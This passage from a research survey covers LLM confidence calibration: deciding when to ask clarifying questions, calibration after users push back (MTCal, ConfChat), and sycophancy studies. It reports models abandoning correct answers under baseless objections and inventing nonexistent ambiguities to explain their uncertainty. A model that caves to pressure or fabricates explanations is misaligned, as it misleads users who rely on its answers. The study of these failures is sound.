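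| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on the other set | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.268 / 0.746 | 0.189 / 0.779 | 0.107 / 0.815 |
| MIMIC | 0.124 / 0.689 | 0.167 / 0.746 | 0.098 / 0.819 |

Ranking improved in both directions, but the model kept the general level of confidence it had learned in training. It was too confident when trained on the easier MIMIC cases and tested on MedQA. In the other direction it was not confident enough, and its Brier score was worse than without training.

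A separate model can also learn to provide the confidence estimate. Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict Kimi's success rates from only the question and evidence, and its Brier score matched or beat that of Kimi's own trained estimate on all three datasets. An operator who can't train a rented chatbot could try the same method with a set of graded answers.

### Deciding when to ask the user

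A chatbot that lacks information can ask for it, so low confidence seems like a good reason to ask. Zhang and colleagues suggest this use but did not test it, because their models could not ask questions.

Low confidence alone doesn't justify asking the user a clarifying question. In the example with the cat and the two fish, asking whether the animal lives in water raises the expected chance of a right guess from 60% to 80%, which may be worth the user's time. But suppose a model is 60% sure that the capital of Myanmar is Yangon. Clarifying the question wouldn't help, so its confidence would stay at 60%. The operator therefore needs to estimate how much an answer would help, which depends on both what the model knows and what the user left out.

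*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the benefit of clarifying a question varies between models. The study used 1,832 search questions, more than half of them ambiguous. One was about the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", who could be Merry Clayton (on the record) or Lisa Fischer (on tour). When the researchers supplied the intended meaning, simulating a perfect clarifying question, Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%. Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%, because the model mostly lacked the facts.

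By default, the six models in this study asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of questions. Baan and colleagues then showed each model ten of its own sampled answers and told it to answer, ask for clarification or abstain. Another model simulated the user and replied to the clarifying questions. After a second round of samples, the best version of the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 points, excluding questions on which a model abstained. For the Qwen models, abstaining accounted for most of the gain.

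The models were good at noticing which questions they found difficult but poor at identifying why. When they could see the samples, 55 to 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52 to 55% of those they answered directly. Gemini picked out ambiguous questions better without seeing its samples (77% against 64%). When the samples disagreed because of missing knowledge, models sometimes explained the disagreement by inventing an ambiguity, such as film adaptations that don't exist. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar confusion, in which models ask the user to clarify a question when the problem is in the retrieved documents.

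An earlier study found that conversation length also makes uncertainty harder to interpret. Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023), in *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, trained small models to place coloured blocks in Minecraft by following a person's instructions. They tested whether the models were more uncertain about instructions that had led human builders to ask a question. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.65, barely better than chance. Removing the colour from a clear instruction raised uncertainty in up to 95% of cases, but the models' usual level of uncertainty varied so much between instructions that no single threshold worked.

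Uncertainty in that study also grew with the length of the conversation and the size of the structure, even over a range where the builder performed equally well. A fixed threshold would therefore trigger more questions as the work went on, even if the instructions stayed just as clear. Zhang and colleagues use a placebo to test for the opposite fault, confidence that rises only because the conversation gets longer.

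Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to separate the sources of uncertainty by having five newer models, including GPT-5.1, output two numbers at each step: confidence in the next action and how incompletely the user has specified the task. If the second number is 0.5 or above, a clarifying question is required. The tasks were online shopping and simulated housework, and half of them lacked a necessary detail, such as the colour of a shirt or which object to move.

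This produced better decisions about when to ask than a single confidence score did, as measured by F1. F1 averaged 0.455 for shopping and 0.68 for housework. But a program that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which is clearly better than the models in shopping and about the same in housework. Accuracy is more informative here, because always asking would score only 50%. The models averaged about 49% in shopping and 68% in housework, so only the housework result shows that they recognised missing details.

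The best threshold also depended on the model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 on housework from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07, because GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions.

Matsnev also combined GPT-5.1's action confidence across all steps of a task to predict whether the task would succeed. On the standard housework tasks, the best combination had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. The number of steps alone reached 0.96 to 0.99, because the agent took more steps on tasks it failed.

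## Calibration after a user pushes back (2026)

The clues in the guessing games were all true, but real users sometimes object to a chatbot's answer even when it is right. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (not the team that ran the games) asked three open language models factual questions, objected to every answer, and measured calibration before and after the objections.

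The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions, with 1,000 from each for testing. Each objection was drawn at random from eight short messages written by GPT-5, such as "Are you certain about that?" and "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." Only one message included a different answer, and none gave a reason. The model had to reply in one to four words, so it could not explain or hedge. The objections continued until the model changed its answer or the conversation reached five turns.

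Right and wrong answers were challenged in the same way, so an objection that named no rival answer gave no evidence of whether the model was wrong. A model that accounted for this would have kept both its answer and its confidence.

### Measuring each turn separately

ECE@T is ordinary ECE, calculated only from the answers at turn $T$:

$$\text{ECE@}T=\sum_b \frac{n_{T,b}}{N_T}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_T(b)-\text{conf}_T(b)\bigr|.$$

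The alternative, ECE@D, puts the answers from all turns into the same bins, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Like the earlier model that always reported 0.7 on cooking and law, a chatbot could be 20 points underconfident before an objection and 20 points overconfident after it, yet have an ECE@D of zero. The paper proves that perfect calibration at every turn does guarantee calibration when all turns are pooled.

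The comparison between turns 1 and 2 is the cleanest because it includes every question. From turn 3 on, the data include only conversations in which the model has kept its answer so far.

### The effect of one objection

Each cell gives ECE in percentage points at turn 1 and then at turn 2. Likelihood is the length-normalised probability of the answer, and the Platt scaling column rescales it:

| | Likelihood | Platt scaling | Self-consistency | Stated confidence | P(True) |
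|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 6.4 → 26.4 | 12.9 → 26.4 | 19.8 → 28.1 | 22.0 → 41.7 | 22.9 → 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 7.3 → 21.6 | 10.0 → 13.4 | 33.0 → 30.1 | 15.1 → 32.1 | 18.2 → 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 24.1 → 35.0 | 20.7 → 33.8 | 20.9 → 21.8 | 41.7 → 51.1 | 32.8 → 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 24.1 → 33.4 | 17.2 → 28.9 | 15.0 → 25.5 | 43.6 → 58.2 | 31.4 → 38.3 |
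| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 12.1 → 24.2 | 7.9 → 10.3 | 21.4 → 24.2 | 20.2 → 35.5 | 17.9 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34.1 → 49.5 | 32.0 → 40.1 | 25.0 → 28.4 | 33.9 → 45.8 | 40.5 → 56.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 10.2 → 15.5 | 9.3 → 10.0 | 30.7 → 36.2 | 26.4 → 30.9 | 25.7 → 27.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SciQ | 15.0 → 21.1 | 16.8 → 18.8 | 44.3 → 47.4 | 15.0 → 19.8 | 14.7 → 19.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 22.4 → 26.2 | 18.4 → 21.6 | 20.4 → 21.7 | 48.1 → 47.4 | 44.4 → 43.6 |

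Calibration error rose in 42 of the 45 comparisons. The average rise was about 10 points for Llama and Qwen but only 3 for Gemma. Error rose most for likelihood and stated confidence, by about 11 points each over the nine rows. It rose by less than 4 points for self-consistency, which was already badly calibrated. Pooling would have hidden much of the increase, as with Llama's likelihood on TriviaQA, where ECE@D is only 9.4.

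Many more of Llama's answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Among the conversations in which its likelihood rose, an average of 23.7% had moved from a right answer to a wrong one. Zhang, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that rising confidence is misleading, but the figure has to be compared with the rate across all conversations. If that rate were 35%, a rise in confidence would be a mildly good sign.

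### The same answers scored without the argument

The model's weights stay the same, but it receives only the question at turn 1 and also receives its earlier answer and the user's objection at turn 2. The likelihood of the new answer depends on all of this text. The model can easily predict a repeat of its earlier answer or of a user's suggestion, whether or not it is true. Likelihoods that are adequately calibrated on bare questions, as Llama's were on TriviaQA, therefore may not be calibrated at turn 2.

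Another experiment in the paper supports this explanation better than the paper itself points out. To compare their remedy with single-turn methods, the researchers took the answers from later turns and computed their likelihood after the original question alone, as if the objection had never happened. The figures appear to come from TriviaQA:

| ECE of the likelihood, turn 1 → turn 2 | With the whole conversation | With the question alone |
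|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 → 26.4 | 7.6 → 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1 → 33.4 | 23.6 → 24.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.2 → 15.5 | 9.2 → 10.3 |

For Llama, the rise shrinks from 20 points to less than one. The answers are the same, so the difference comes from the text the model reads while scoring them. An operator with access to token probabilities could use this as a fix, with one extra pass over a short answer and no training. It can't work for replies that make sense only in light of earlier messages.

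*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows that repeating a question can raise likelihood. When Qwen2.5-7B answered TriviaQA questions a second time, average likelihood rose by 14 points, while accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.0%. When Tran told the model that its answer was correct, likelihood also rose by 14 points and accuracy fell to 56.5%. The user's approval therefore raised likelihood no more than repetition alone did.

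Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) conclude in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight, which suggests that a tendency to please the user may not be the main reason they give in. They retested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on exam questions the models had answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. Telling them that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference. The study measured answers, not confidence, but its explanation fits a model that becomes sure of whatever its input supports.

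### A probe trained on challenged answers

As a remedy, Zhang, Li and colleagues propose MTCal, a probe that leaves the language model unchanged. The probe is a two-layer network that takes the model's final-layer activations, averaged over the text, and outputs a confidence.

Ideally, training would minimise ECE@T directly, but sorting answers into bins makes ECE unsuitable for gradient-based training. MTCal therefore uses a substitute target:

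1. Sort the training answers from each turn into bins by their likelihood.
2. Calculate the share of right answers in each bin.
3. Train the probe to output that share for every answer in the bin, with the squared difference as the loss.

If 55 of 100 answers at turn 2 with a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9 are right, all hundred get a target of 0.55.

With 800 training questions per dataset, this reduced ECE at turn 2 to between 2.3 and 9.2 points across the nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on TriviaQA, it was 2.3, compared with 21.3 for a version whose targets pooled all turns, although that version's ECE@D was only 8.4.

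A weakness of the substitute target is that it depends only on the turn and the likelihood, so a lookup table of past accuracies would match it exactly, without a probe. Platt scaling fitted separately for each turn would be the obvious comparison, but the study's Platt scaling ignores the conversation history. The target also does not train the probe to separate right answers from wrong ones within a bin. On Natural Questions, MTCal's Brier scores were between 21.0 and 22.8, while giving every answer 50% would score 25. MTCal had the best Brier score in eight of the nine combinations, but on SciQ with Gemma, stated confidence was better (10.7 against 12.2).

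After training on TriviaQA, the probe's calibration on unfamiliar questions from SciQ and Natural Questions was only slightly worse than after training on those datasets, and clearly better than Platt scaling's. This is encouraging, but all three datasets have short factual answers, and the models answered in the same brief format throughout.

The probe's training and test conversations drew the user's objections from the same eight messages and had the same limit of five turns. The low error therefore applies to new questions from a familiar kind of user, and doesn't show how the probe would perform with a user who gives reasons, cites a source or keeps arguing for twenty turns.

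A probe trained without objections can fail when a user objects. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to bare questions, then tested it without retraining while he argued for wrong answers. On questions held out from training, its ECE rose from 11.8 to 26.0, and its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. MTCal avoids this failure because its training includes objections, but a new kind of objection could cause a similar failure.

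### When the user is right

An operator also can't assume that objections are as uninformative as they were in the MTCal experiment. On Tran's 200 main questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at turn 2 was 44.5% when the user argued for a wrong answer and 84.5% when the user argued for the right one. A calibrator trained on the first kind of user would be about 40 points underconfident with the second if its average confidence stayed the same.

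In the paper's example conversation, the model answered "Henry IV" when asked for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. It repeated that answer twice under pressure, and MTCal's confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75. Confidence fell to 0.44 when the model switched to "Henry of Grosmont". Lower confidence after a switch makes sense if users object at random, because most switches are then mistakes. But a switch would more often be an improvement if the user were a history teacher who objected only to wrong answers.

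ConfChat, the second part of the remedy, uses this confidence to choose the model's words. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens and scores each one as

$$s = 0.4\,p + 0.6\,c,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability and $c$ is MTCal's confidence if the reply continues with it. After the first turn, ConfChat also computes scores from the original question alone and adds the two scores for any token that appears in both lists. A token in only one list keeps its single score.

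Suppose someone asks for the capital of Myanmar and then suggests Yangon, and treat each name as one token:

| | Score from the question alone | Score after the suggestion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naypyidaw | 0.66 | 0.48 | 1.14 |
| Yangon | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Without the first column, the model would switch from the right answer to Yangon. But the same scoring would also favor a wrong first answer over a correction. A correction that wasn't among the first five candidates is at an even greater disadvantage, because it can score at most about 1, while an answer that was among them can reach 2.

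Zhang, Li and colleagues report that ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by 1.3% on average and kept accuracy relatively stable through later objections. It did better than a prompt that warned the model about misleading users and than CARG, a method that writes the model's confidence into the conversation. They didn't test it with users who supply correct answers, so the results don't show how many good corrections it blocks.

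That drawback may be considerable. When Shapira and colleagues tested models with both right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the position came from a source described as trustworthy, they adopted it 27% and 98% of the time. Prompts that made models defer less to users also made them defer less to trustworthy sources.

### Too little confidence in the old answer, too much in the new one

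Other studies report that criticism makes models underconfident. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models two possible latitudes for a city, then showed them advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy. They used that accuracy to calculate how far the models' confidence should move.

If a model is 80% confident in its choice and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives

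$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}=0.63.$$

When Gemma 3 12B was not shown its earlier answer, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as the rule allows. In this example, a shift of that size would lower confidence to 0.37. Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, with a ratio of 1.1.

Across all questions where the advice opposed the model's earlier answer and that answer was hidden, confidence in the original choice was 30 points too low. This can be the same error as the overconfidence after objections, because the studies measured confidence in different answers. Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the original choice even when the model abandoned it, which it did 85% of the time in this condition. There were only two options, so confidence in the other option was 30 points too high. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured confidence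 in the current answer, so a model that gives in too easily appears overconfident in their results.

In a chat, the model's earlier answer normally remains visible to it, and this also affects its confidence. With its answer visible and no advice, Gemma's confidence was 21 points too high. With opposing advice, it was still 9 points too high, and the model changed its answer only 39% of the time. The effect of the visible answer evidently outweighed the model's overreaction to criticism. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies.

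A second reason for conflicting findings is that the measures of confidence don't move together. Tran compared four of them on the same 195 TriviaQA conversations, in which the user argued for a wrong answer and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 59% to 44%:

| | ECE, turn 1 → turn 2 | AUROC, turn 1 → turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 49.7 → 37.5 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Likelihood | 23.0 → 41.1 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
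| Probe trained on bare questions | 11.8 → 26.0 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
| P(True) | 22.0 → 20.3 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

P(True) remained the most reliable measure. When the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85, so the model was giving an answer that its own check rated as unlikely to be true. This drop is a useful warning sign, but the table covers only one model and one type of message. The eight mostly empty objections raised the same model's P(True) error on the same dataset from 31.4 to 38.3.

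The lower ECE of stated confidence is misleading. Average confidence fell from 28% to 10%, but it was roughly 30 points below accuracy at both turns. The MTCal study found that ECE rose for the same model and dataset. Differences in how the two studies asked the model for its confidence could explain the conflict, especially as other experiments found Qwen2.5's stated confidence far too high. Tran found a consistent fall in stated confidence only in Qwen2.5-7B, and Phi-4's rose.

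Asking a model to state its confidence can also affect whether it changes its answer when a user pushes back. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that stated confidence declined over several rounds of persuasion before an answer changed, so it could serve as an early warning. But in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, models were on average less resistant to persuasion when they had to state their confidence.

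Reasoning models give in less often, but their confidence may be no better at predicting when they will. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put nine of them through eight rounds of objections to correct answers. Accuracy over these rounds averaged 95%, ranging from 86% for Claude 4.5 to 99% for GPT-5.1. Confidence, taken from the probability of the final answer phrase, averaged 93.5% and hardly varied. It barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.57. This is a clearer problem than the systematic overconfidence the paper reports, since average confidence was slightly below average accuracy.

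CARG didn't help these models. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 98.5% without CARG, 98.3% when the conversation included the confidence of the answer phrase, and 98.9% when it included random numbers instead. The differences are too small to show that random numbers work better, but there is no evidence here that real confidence scores help.

### Telling the calibrator how the user behaved

In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) found that Brier scores mostly improved when users suggested an answer, which seems to contradict the finding that pushback harms calibration. But they refitted Platt scaling for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, so the calibrator was always adjusted to how reliable its users were.

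The Brier score also falls when accuracy moves away from 50%. If misleading suggestions reduce accuracy from 50% to 20%, a program that always states the average accuracy as its confidence improves from 0.25 to 0.16, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When models predicted how a conversation between people would end, the improvement was 12 to 13 points with only right suggestions, 7 to 10 with only wrong ones, and just 1 to 4 with a mixture.

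Sicilia and colleagues also propose SyRoUP, a version of Platt scaling that fits separate parameters for each type of user behaviour: no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated certainty, a suggestion with "I am about 20% sure", and the same with 80%. When simulated users' stated certainty matched how often they were right, SyRoUP explained 5.0% of the variation in whether the model's predictions were correct, while ordinary Platt scaling did slightly worse than always predicting the average accuracy. When the users' certainty was uninformative, SyRoUP explained only 0.2%.

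Rescaling may also leave more error in a model whose training rewarded agreement. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three models after applying matrix scaling, an extension of temperature scaling that can also shift and mix the raw scores. The sycophantic model needed the largest correction and still had more systematic error afterwards than a model with neutral fine-tuning.
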